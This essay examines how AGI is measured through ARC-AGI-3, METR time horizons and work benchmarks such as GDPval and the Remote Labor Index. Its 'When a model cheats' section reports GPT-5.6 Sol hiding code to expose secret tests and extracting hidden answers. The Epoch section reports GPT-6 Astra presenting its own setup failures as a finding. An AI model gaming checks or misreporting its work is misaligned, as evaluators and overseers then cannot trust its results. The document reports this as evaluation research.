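Each level's weight equals its number, so later levels count for more, and the weights in a six-level game add up to 21. An agent that matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many moves as the baseline on the fourth, and gets stuck on the fifth would score (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 21, or 33%, for the game. However well it played those four levels, it couldn't score more than 10/21, or 48%, because ARC Prize caps the score at the weighted share of levels completed. The final result is the average over all the games.

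### What 100% means

ARC Prize launched the benchmark with the line "Humans score 100%". To get the baseline, it paid nearly 500 members of the public to play in 90-minute sessions at a test centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, once each, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. The baseline for a level is the median number of moves among the people who completed that level. (ARC Prize first used the second-best player, but found that one lucky run could then set the standard.)

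So a typical person would score below 100%. Across the public games in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, players finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the fourteen who tried another did. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the same logs that the average tester scored 48%.

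A forum commenter, momom2, calls the contrast between people and AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize chose its measure to get the result it wanted. The baseline excludes people who fail a level, while a model that fails gets zero. momom2 is right about this asymmetry, and "easy for humans" overstates how easy a game is when most testers couldn't finish it. But the asymmetry doesn't fully account for the early results, because a system that scored below 1% was also far below 48%.

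### From below 1% to 99.9%

The table gives scores on the hidden games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. The standard harness is the same for every company's model, while a provider adapter uses the developer's own features for managing context. The December figures are from Faisal.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
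| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

ARC Prize reviewed 160 recordings of games and reasoning for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* to see why that spring's models failed. The models usually noticed what a move did but couldn't turn it into a rule for the whole game. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had seen by its sixth move that one key rotated the container and another poured paint, but it never combined the two. The models also mistook new games for old ones, and GPT-5.5 played one as if it were Breakout.

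A system could win a level even when it misunderstood the game. Opus finished the first level of another game in 37 moves while working from the wrong theory that a click teleported its character. It kept using that theory in the second level, where the player has to push objects and match shapes, and never recovered.

Four months later, GPT-6 Astra could do nearly all of this. With the provider adapter and its highest reasoning setting, it used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI to need much more exploration than people even when it could finish the games. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model has worked out the mechanics, it generally needs about as few moves as a person.

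Astra's notes give some idea of how it did this. Other models had also invented abbreviations, but Astra's were unusually precise and dense. In a game with coloured mechanisms that change length, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered plan for the mechanisms in colours 8 and 10. In another game, it used one short line to record the turn, its coordinates, that it was carrying nothing and which way it was facing. ARC Prize describes these notes as algebraic shorthand that Astra made up as it played, and not quite a programming language.

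In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra run code. For a maze with guards, Astra wrote programs for finding its way, for combat and for moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. The human testers had no such tools, so that test measures the model and its tools together.

In September, Astra still cost far more per game than people did. Its best run in the standard harness cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 a game, and the 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. These costs don't count against Astra under Chollet's definition, which is about how much experience a system needs, not how much it costs to run.

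### Which score counts

In July, OpenAI had looked into the poor result of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found the reason for the gap between Astra's two scores. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol was left with a record of its moves and its own brief notes, so it had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction to summarise old material instead of dropping it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

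Astra's provider adapter makes the same two changes, and it isn't clear which matters more because ARC Prize hasn't published separate results for each. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra's score rose from 35.2% in the standard harness to 96.7% with the adapter. If that setting leaves little hidden reasoning to preserve, most of this gain must have come from keeping a better record of the game.

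The best argument for the standard score is that it allows a fair comparison. Every company's model gets the same minimal interface, with all the information it needs to solve the game, and has to decide what to write down. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to succeed under these conditions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the same harness as Sol, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still far higher.

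ARC Prize also had good reason to distrust harnesses. Before the launch, it tested one from Duke University, whose designers had worked with three of the public games. On a version of one game they hadn't seen, the harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another unseen game, Opus scored 0% with or without the harness. These results mostly measure how well the designers' strategy suits a particular game.

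But the provider adapter contains no strategy for any game. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that every customer can use, as long as ARC Prize reports them and the cost. OpenAI uses both of the adapter's settings in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, so the adapter is closer than the standard harness to what customers get.

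The human testers also remembered their reasoning from one move to the next. A person who forgot the reasons for every move would probably do badly at these games too, and no one would take the result as a measure of how fast that person learns.

The adapter score is therefore the better answer to Chollet's question, though whether keeping a long record amounts to learning is a separate matter. The standard score is still useful because it shows that Astra played much worse when it had to choose what to write down than when its memory was intact. This weakness could matter in any long job where an agent has to rely on its own notes. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

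*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Schema, a harness built specially for the benchmark. Schema has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan moves. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, up from 38.3% on the same games with OpenAI's settings.

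That shows how much a good method can get out of an unchanged model, but it is weak evidence about unfamiliar games, because anyone can study the public ones. Zeng and colleagues also used a higher reasoning setting to rerun games that had scored below 80, and kept the better result. To show how little a public score can mean, ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

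The 2026 competition used hidden games and required entries to run offline. Tufa Labs, a research group, won with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a system that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. The system is built around a compressed open model and ran for nine hours on a single graphics processor. It tests guesses about a game's rules in short bursts of moves, then saves confirmed rules, failed guesses and useful scripts in files. It never trains its weights on the test games.

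ARC Prize tested Astra on different games from those in the competition, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, if a specialised system running on one processor can get three-quarters of the marks, doing well at these games probably takes much less than general intelligence.

### Why full marks would not prove AGI

ARC Prize warned at the launch that saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not be proof of AGI, and it repeated the warning when Astra saturated it. Unlike most real work, the games have a narrow format and a definite goal, and the same move in the same position always has the same result. Mike Knoop, the other co-founder of ARC Prize, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

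This is reasonable, since the games, like the tests of mental abilities, can rule AGI out better than they can confirm it. ARC Prize was less careful when AI systems were doing worse than people at the games. When it published its human results, it wrote that AGI would be here "when a system can learn like a human", and called the data the "receipt" showing that AGI had not arrived. By ARC Prize's own measure, Astra now learns these games in fewer moves than people do, so the data no longer shows that AGI has not arrived.

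Chollet's original worry also remains. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper warns that a developer could train a model on large numbers of imitation games, and ARC Prize did not address whether OpenAI had done so in its analysis of Astra. Such training is harder than it was with the puzzles because the hidden games have unfamiliar mechanics, but it is still possible. If OpenAI did train Astra this way, some of its 99.9% score reflects practice rather than fast learning.

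In December 2024, Chollet proposed a broader criterion, that AGI will have arrived when it is impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Chollet and colleagues still use this criterion. It explains why ARC Prize replaces each benchmark that AI beats, which might otherwise look like changing the standard after AI has met it. The drawback is that no single benchmark could ever confirm AGI. The evidence would be a failed search for such tasks, and Chollet gives no rule for how long people should search.

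In September ARC Prize was considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI. By December it was planning to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that the new test will focus on the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas and not just known ones. The organisers accept that AI can now work through open problems once someone has formalised them, and cite the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an example.

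A test of invention may not fit easily with Chollet's criterion, because most people can't produce a new idea on demand. If ordinary people also fail ARC-AGI-4, an AI system's failure will not be evidence that the system falls short of AGI.

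## Measuring how long a task a system can finish

An ARC-AGI-3 game fits into a 90-minute session, but many paid projects take days or months. METR, a research non-profit, measures how well AI agents perform as tasks get longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes with a stated probability. Length seemed a good thing to measure, according to METR's blog post of the same title (2025), because agents often seemed to have the skill for each step but struggled to string many steps together.

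### How METR finds a horizon

METR's task set as of early 2026 had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest are on the level of looking up a fact, and the hardest take a skilled person more than a day. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. *Time people on each task.* METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and asks them to work as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task.
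2. *Run the agent several times.* METR puts the model in a harness and makes six attempts at each task. (In the 2025 version it made about eight, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.) A program scores each attempt, and people review any that look like cheating.
3. *Fit a curve.* For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% to near 0%, to predict the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. On a logarithmic scale each doubling is an equal step, so going from one minute to two counts as much as going from eight hours to sixteen.
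4. *Read off the horizons.* The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve in a form equivalent to this:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human. The constant a is larger for a more capable agent, and b sets how fast success falls with each doubling of the task's length. The odds of success are p / (1 − p). At 50% the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so the 50% horizon is 2^(a/b). At 80% the odds are 4, so the 80% horizon is 2^((a − ln 4)/b).

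A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work on its own. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Many small jobs don't count as one long task. METR treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could share them out. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem.

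The 50% is an average over tasks, and a system usually either succeeds at a given task every time or fails every time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. All runs had the same result in 83% of system-task pairs, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Someone who learned which two-hour tasks an agent with a two-hour horizon could do would therefore get much better than even odds by giving it those tasks.

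### What two horizons imply about other tasks

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes. Going from 70 minutes to 12 hours takes about 3.4 doublings, over which the odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:1. Each doubling therefore multiplies the odds by about 0.66. A 32-hour task is another 1.4 doublings beyond 12 hours, which lowers the odds to 0.56:1, or a 36% chance of success.

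The formula will give an answer for any length of task, however far from the data. One way to see what those answers are worth is to fit a different curve through the same two points. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, describes analyses of METR's data that used a Weibull curve, a standard shape in the study of how long things last before they fail. For the imaginary agent, the two curves give these results:

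| Human time | Logistic curve | Weibull curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 97% |
| 70 minutes | 80% | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 32 hours | 36% | 33% |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 4.6% | 0.02% |
| Longest task with a 99% chance | 19 seconds | 7 seconds |

The logistic and Weibull curves predict nearly the same chance of success on a 32-hour task, which is just longer than METR's longest tasks in this set. For a task that takes a year, the logistic curve predicts a chance about 190 times as high as the Weibull curve does, and nobody has results on such tasks to show which is closer. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler (2026)*, which applied METR's method to maths and programming puzzles, calls the logistic curve a convenient form rather than a description of how a model's reasoning breaks down.

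The 99% figure may reflect a few one-minute tasks that the agent always fails, rather than the agent being unreliable at all of them. If one task in fifty has a faulty scoring program, even a perfect agent will score only 98%. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could change the result.

Even the 80% horizon depends on whether the 80% chance of success applies to a task picked at random or to one of typical difficulty. These differ because some tasks are much harder for AI than others of the same length. Zhao reports that a reanalysis by Jonas Moss found that the choice changes the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

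### Why longer tasks go wrong more often

The simplest explanation, which Toby Ord proposed in 2025, is that an agent has a fixed chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute's worth of human work. Every agent would then have a half-life. If it succeeded on half of all one-hour tasks, it would succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour ones. Later analyses found that success rates fall more slowly than this as tasks get longer, and Ord concluded that an agent's risk of failure probably declines as it gets further into a task.

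Zhao shows that the curve can't support this conclusion. An agent might find half of all tasks easy and half hard, with a constant risk of failure per minute within each task. As tasks get longer, it soon fails almost all of the hard ones but still completes many of the easy ones. The overall curve then flattens, just as it would if the agent's risk of failure per minute fell during each task. Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations, but only if we assume that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task.

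Zhao tested that assumption on artificial tasks with two openly available reasoning models. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the early steps that both versions shared. The largest part of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists in the prompt. These tasks are far simpler than METR's, but the results suggest that an agent that does well on short tasks may fail at the same steps within a long one.

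### The trend since 2019

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the task set, raising the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The table shows some of the revised estimates and a later one for Claude Opus 4.6, with METR's 95% confidence intervals.

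| Model | Year | 50% horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

With the new tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by more than half. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The research group Epoch AI also found a recent acceleration on other measures, but warns that it is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and reinforcement learning works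 best.

METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was 14.5 hours. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes, and the estimate fell to about 12 hours. The correction was small compared with the estimate's interval, whose upper end is twelve times its lower end. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, but she still took it as a sign that her January forecast of 24 hours by the end of the year had been much too conservative.

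METR published a larger update on 20 November 2026. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the update includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original set, as well as more open-ended work that people have to judge.

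Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is about three doublings from Claude Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours, which would take about 11 months at that rate. Astra came out about ten months after Opus 4.5, so the two horizons are roughly consistent, even though they come from different task sets.

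The horizon of one working week is much less certain than the earlier horizons, because most of the human times in the new set are estimates. If the estimators were consistently wrong by a factor of two, the true horizon would be half a week or two weeks. The doubling time could still be right, since multiplying every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect the rate of growth. But it would be wrong if people misjudged month-long tasks more badly than day-long ones.

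### Too few long tasks, and doubtful human times

A test can measure an agent's horizon well only if it has plenty of tasks that the agent sometimes fails. By May 2026, the January set was running out of such tasks. Claude Mythos Preview's measured horizon was at least 16 hours, and METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder. In this range, a different result on one or two tasks can move the horizon by many hours.

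Adding longer tasks takes a lot of skilled work. METR typically has about four people attempt each task, so timing a one-month task would take four months of work, and some of those people might fail. This is probably why METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Across the whole set, Nguyen and Fithian found that 29% of the human times were expert values.

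Even the measured times may be biased, because METR leaves out everyone who failed. If two engineers finish a task in three hours and two others give up after eight, METR bases the human time only on the two who finished, so the task looks shorter than it was for the group. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%, so leaving them out understates what the models can do.

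METR also expects an error in the other direction, because the people it hires don't know the project and so probably take longer than someone who does the same kind of work every day. An eight-hour horizon is closer to a day's work by a new freelancer than by an experienced employee, who might finish the same task much faster.

ErnestScribbler's main finding is that the trend is much more reliable than the individual horizons. A consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but every variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave its harder tasks to better engineers. If it did, the human times for those tasks would be too short compared with those for the easy tasks, and the doubling time would be wrong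 too.

Nguyen and Fithian point out that difficulty for AI doesn't rise evenly with the time a task takes people. Tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Models therefore went from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Difficulty could level off again, or rise very steeply, among tasks that take weeks, and nobody will know until models have attempted enough of them.

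### When a model cheats

Scoring by computer makes these tests practical, but a model can exploit it. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in its standard harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests its final answer had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

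METR calculated Sol's 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, is the most defensible of these because an agent that cheats hasn't done the job. But it probably underestimates what Sol can do, since Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly if cheating had been impossible. Counting cheating as success is worse because it gives Sol credit for beating the scoring program, which is a real skill but not the one the horizon is meant to measure.

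Leaving the attempts out removes all the results on several of the long tasks that matter most. The upper end of the interval is then 11,400 hours, or more than five working years, so the test effectively found no upper limit. METR regards none of the three as a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

Cheating also makes models harder to compare. METR believes the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat, so a small change to a prompt could change a model's measured horizon by hours even if its ability stayed the same. Two models with the same horizon might also differ in what they could do honestly, if one lost points for cheating and the other for failing.

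### Software and everything else

METR chose tasks with clear instructions and results that a program can check. It admits that these tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work, which involves other people and has no automatic score. In its original study, agents did worse on messier tasks. In follow-up research, they scored substantially lower when METR judged the whole piece of work instead of relying on an automatic test.

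*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as the real ones at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. Faisal puts the real horizons at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes for Google.

Part of this gap may come from the extrapolation. Naam uses an index of many benchmarks to predict what METR would have found for each model, and the 80% horizon is especially sensitive to the method of calculation. But METR's own results with messy work also suggest a gap, so a large difference between tidy tasks and ordinary ones is believable, even if the figures of 33 and 41 are too precise.

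This matters most to people who use the chart for forecasting. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called METR's test the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI. It also notes that people who share the chart often conclude that AI will soon replace a large share of office workers. The steady doubling is good evidence that models keep getting better at checkable software tasks, but it doesn't help much to predict when they could do a particular office job, which may depend on tasks whose horizon is far shorter or is growing at a different rate.

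### Whether any horizon would amount to AGI

Some long tasks seem to require most of what people mean by general intelligence. A person who spends a year building a large piece of software has to break the goal into parts, learn unfamiliar tools, remember why she made earlier decisions and recover from mistakes she notices only months later. Since METR doesn't count work that splits into independent pieces, an agent couldn't get a one-year horizon just by doing many short jobs well. If an agent completed such projects as dependably as skilled people do, it would be hard to argue that it couldn't plan or that it lacked any useful form of long-term memory.

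A system that can finish long software tasks might still be unable to do most other kinds of work. METR expects horizons for economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so an agent could have a one-year horizon in software and a one-hour horizon in another field. In some areas the measure hardly works. When METR tried it on tasks that involve understanding video, it found only a weak link between how long people took and whether AI succeeded. Measuring a horizon also requires knowing roughly how long a task takes a person, which is guesswork for tasks no person has finished.

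The objection about breadth seems to rule out defining AGI by a single horizon in software, however long. It doesn't rule out a definition based on the shortest horizon across many fields, but that definition would also have to choose a success rate, and 50% is arbitrary. People also fail more often as tasks get longer, but an analysis by Hamilton, which Zhao cites, shows their success rate falling much more slowly than that of leading models. On Hamilton's figures, if a person and a model both succeed half the time at some length, then on tasks ten times as long the person would succeed about 20% of the time and the model between 0.4% and 6%.

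A better criterion would therefore be that the agent is at least as likely as a skilled person to succeed at tasks of any length in any field. Checking this would require success rates for people on tasks that take weeks or months, and hardly anyone has collected those, even for software.

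## Comparing AI with people at paid work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". In April 2026, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, published principles that put less weight on AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed an "employment test" in 2005, which AI programs pass if they can do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes his suggestion to measure progress by the fraction of these jobs that AI programs can do. His lecture slides list examples, including financial examiner, computer programmer, housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper. *What is AGI?* (2013), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with advanced AI, calls the employment test more demanding than one in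 which a robot earns a university degree. That seems right, since most graduates still have to learn their jobs.

### What the two definitions leave open

Suppose an economy has 100 workers, 70 who earn $30,000 a year and 30 who earn $150,000. An AI that could do only the 30 better-paid jobs would cover 30% of the jobs but 68% of the wages, so it would do "most" work by value but not by number of jobs. The reverse would be true of an AI that could do only the other 70 jobs. Nilsson's fraction is a share of jobs, while the charter's phrase "economically valuable" suggests measuring by value. Measuring by value makes it easier for a system without a body to qualify, because office work tends to pay better than manual work.

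Both counts also change as machines improve. Once a machine can do a job cheaply, people stop paying much for it, and workers move to jobs the machine can't do. An AI could therefore do most of what employers paid for in 2018 and still not do most of what they pay for now. Neither definition includes the dated list of jobs it needs.

The charter's definition doesn't mention cost either. On AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of office work, Claude Fable 5 cost more than $31 per task and DeepSeek V4 Flash about four cents, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. A system that outperformed accountants at ten times their price would fit the definition, but few firms would use it.

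OpenAI's charter requires the system to be "highly autonomous", without saying how much checking that allows. It must allow some, since human employees have managers. But a system hasn't replaced an expert if the expert has to check everything it produces.

### How work benchmarks choose and mark tasks

Current benchmarks test AI on individual tasks from paid work rather than on whole jobs. Each task ends in a finished product, such as a report or a 3D model, which graders compare with a professional's version or check against a list of requirements.

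| Benchmark | Work covered | Marking | Recent top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations | Experts choose between the AI's product and a professional's | 74% wins and ties, GPT-5.2 Pro (February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 past freelance projects | Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version | 15.8%, Claude Fable 5 (July 2026) |
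| Agents' Last Exam | Over 1,500 tasks from 55 occupations | Pass rate and mean score | 59.3%, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
| GDPx | 206 tasks in 11 fields | All or nothing in law and finance | 19.3%, GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) |

For GDPval, OpenAI started from the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP and picked occupations in which people do much of their work on a computer. Teams of experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, such as preparing a price quote for a customer of a medical equipment maker. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the AI gets exactly the files it needs, whereas an office worker has to find them among many others. About 5% of the tasks are set in a period that is now over. One is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025, and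 a model with web access can now look up what happened.

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from projects that freelancers had already completed for clients on Upwork, which makes its tasks more realistic than GDPval's. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the averages were 28.9 hours and $633. The index leaves out physical work, work that involves talking to the client, and work whose results take a long time to judge. It also leans towards design, video and 3D modelling, because evaluators must be able to inspect the product on a screen.

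When the index came out, the best agent automated 2.5% of the projects. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 automated 15.8%. Some of that rise comes from a better harness, which gave the newer agents up to 24 hours per project, a virtual desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised each draft until it accepted one or the budget ran out.

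Agents' Last Exam, from a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, has three levels of difficulty. In June 2026 the leader, GPT-5.5, had a pass rate of 24.0% and a mean score of 42.8%, while Fable 5 had 22.0% and 40.5%, according to The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*. The mean scores are higher because an agent can earn partial credit on a task it fails. OpenAI reports 59.3% for Astra, which is probably a mean score, since the 48.7% it lists for Fable 5 is far closer to Fable 5's mean in June than to its pass rate. So Astra probably completes fewer than 59% of the tasks. The College Fix reports that every frontier agent the Berkeley researchers tested, including Fable 5, had a success rate of 0% on the hardest level.

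GDPx, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, covers fields such as chip design, law, quantitative trading and biology. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) call it a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP, as GDPval does, because many ordinary tasks aren't valuable enough to justify the price of the best models. They deliberately left out government and real estate. That makes sense for tracking where expensive models will be worth their price, but it is the wrong choice for the charter's question, because "most economically valuable work" includes a great deal of work in government and real estate.

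The GDPx scores also depend on how the scoring treats refusals. Safety filters stop GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 from attempting some tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, so Kan and colleagues publish a second ranking without those fields. A refusal reveals little about a model's ability, but a laboratory that needs the task done still has to hire a person to do it.

### An expert's preference and a client's acceptance

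In February 2026 the top scores were 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. Most of the gap probably comes from differences in the work rather than stricter marking. GDPval is mostly research and writing, which models do well, while the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects involve a lot of images, sound and 3D geometry. Brand and Burnham also mention that the freelance projects take people longer. The Center for AI Safety has since found that agents do no worse on the longer projects in the index, so length is probably not the main reason.

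GDPval is marked differently, though. Its experts say which of two finished products they prefer, or call it a tie. If the professional's report is mediocre, the AI's can win without being good enough to use. An expert might also favour the better-looking document, and Brand and Burnham found little information about how OpenAI gets its experts to judge as a customer would.

In the Remote Labor Index, three evaluators judge whether the AI's product meets the client's brief at least as well as the freelancer's did, so that a reasonable client would accept it. In one project, the agent had to draw a floor plan and produce photorealistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made a good-looking image with an image generator, but the 3D model it also delivered was crude and malformed. Someone comparing only the images might have preferred GPT-5.5's work, but a client who opened the 3D model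 would have rejected it.

The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge to agree with people on older models, then used it on two new ones. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people had accepted 6.25% and 8.33%. It ranked the models in roughly the right order but overstated how good the new ones were, partly because catching faked work takes the same skill with professional software that the agents lack.

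Still, nobody in either test is spending their own money. A real client might accept a slightly worse logo at a tenth of the price, but the index counts that as a failure. Failed attempts also cost money. The Center allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each project. If it spent the full amount every time, each acceptable project would cost about $950, compared with an average of $633 for the freelancers, and someone would still have to find the acceptable ones.

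### Trying to automate one employer

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in the latest round, from November, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. The six included the top two models on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

The tests grew out of an experiment in February 2026, when the Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to get AI to do his job. *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes the method, which is to choose tasks that people regularly do at work, try them with AI, and repeat the tests to see how fast AI improves. The agents failed all of Ho's tasks, but he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

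Epoch used 11 tasks in its October round, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. Epoch marked the results against the requirements it would apply to a person's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task to the model.

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) warns that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the work. The models may have met the easier requirements, and Epoch would have rejected or revised all of their products if a person had submitted them.

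In general, the models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that called for judgement. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still put so much into a chart that it was hard to read, while Epoch's designer made a clean, simple one.

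This is some of the best evidence on the question because the tasks and the standard come from a working organisation. But the sample is small and comes from one employer, which wrote and marked the tasks itself. People's first drafts get sent back too, so it would help to know how often an Epoch employee scores 100% on the first attempt.

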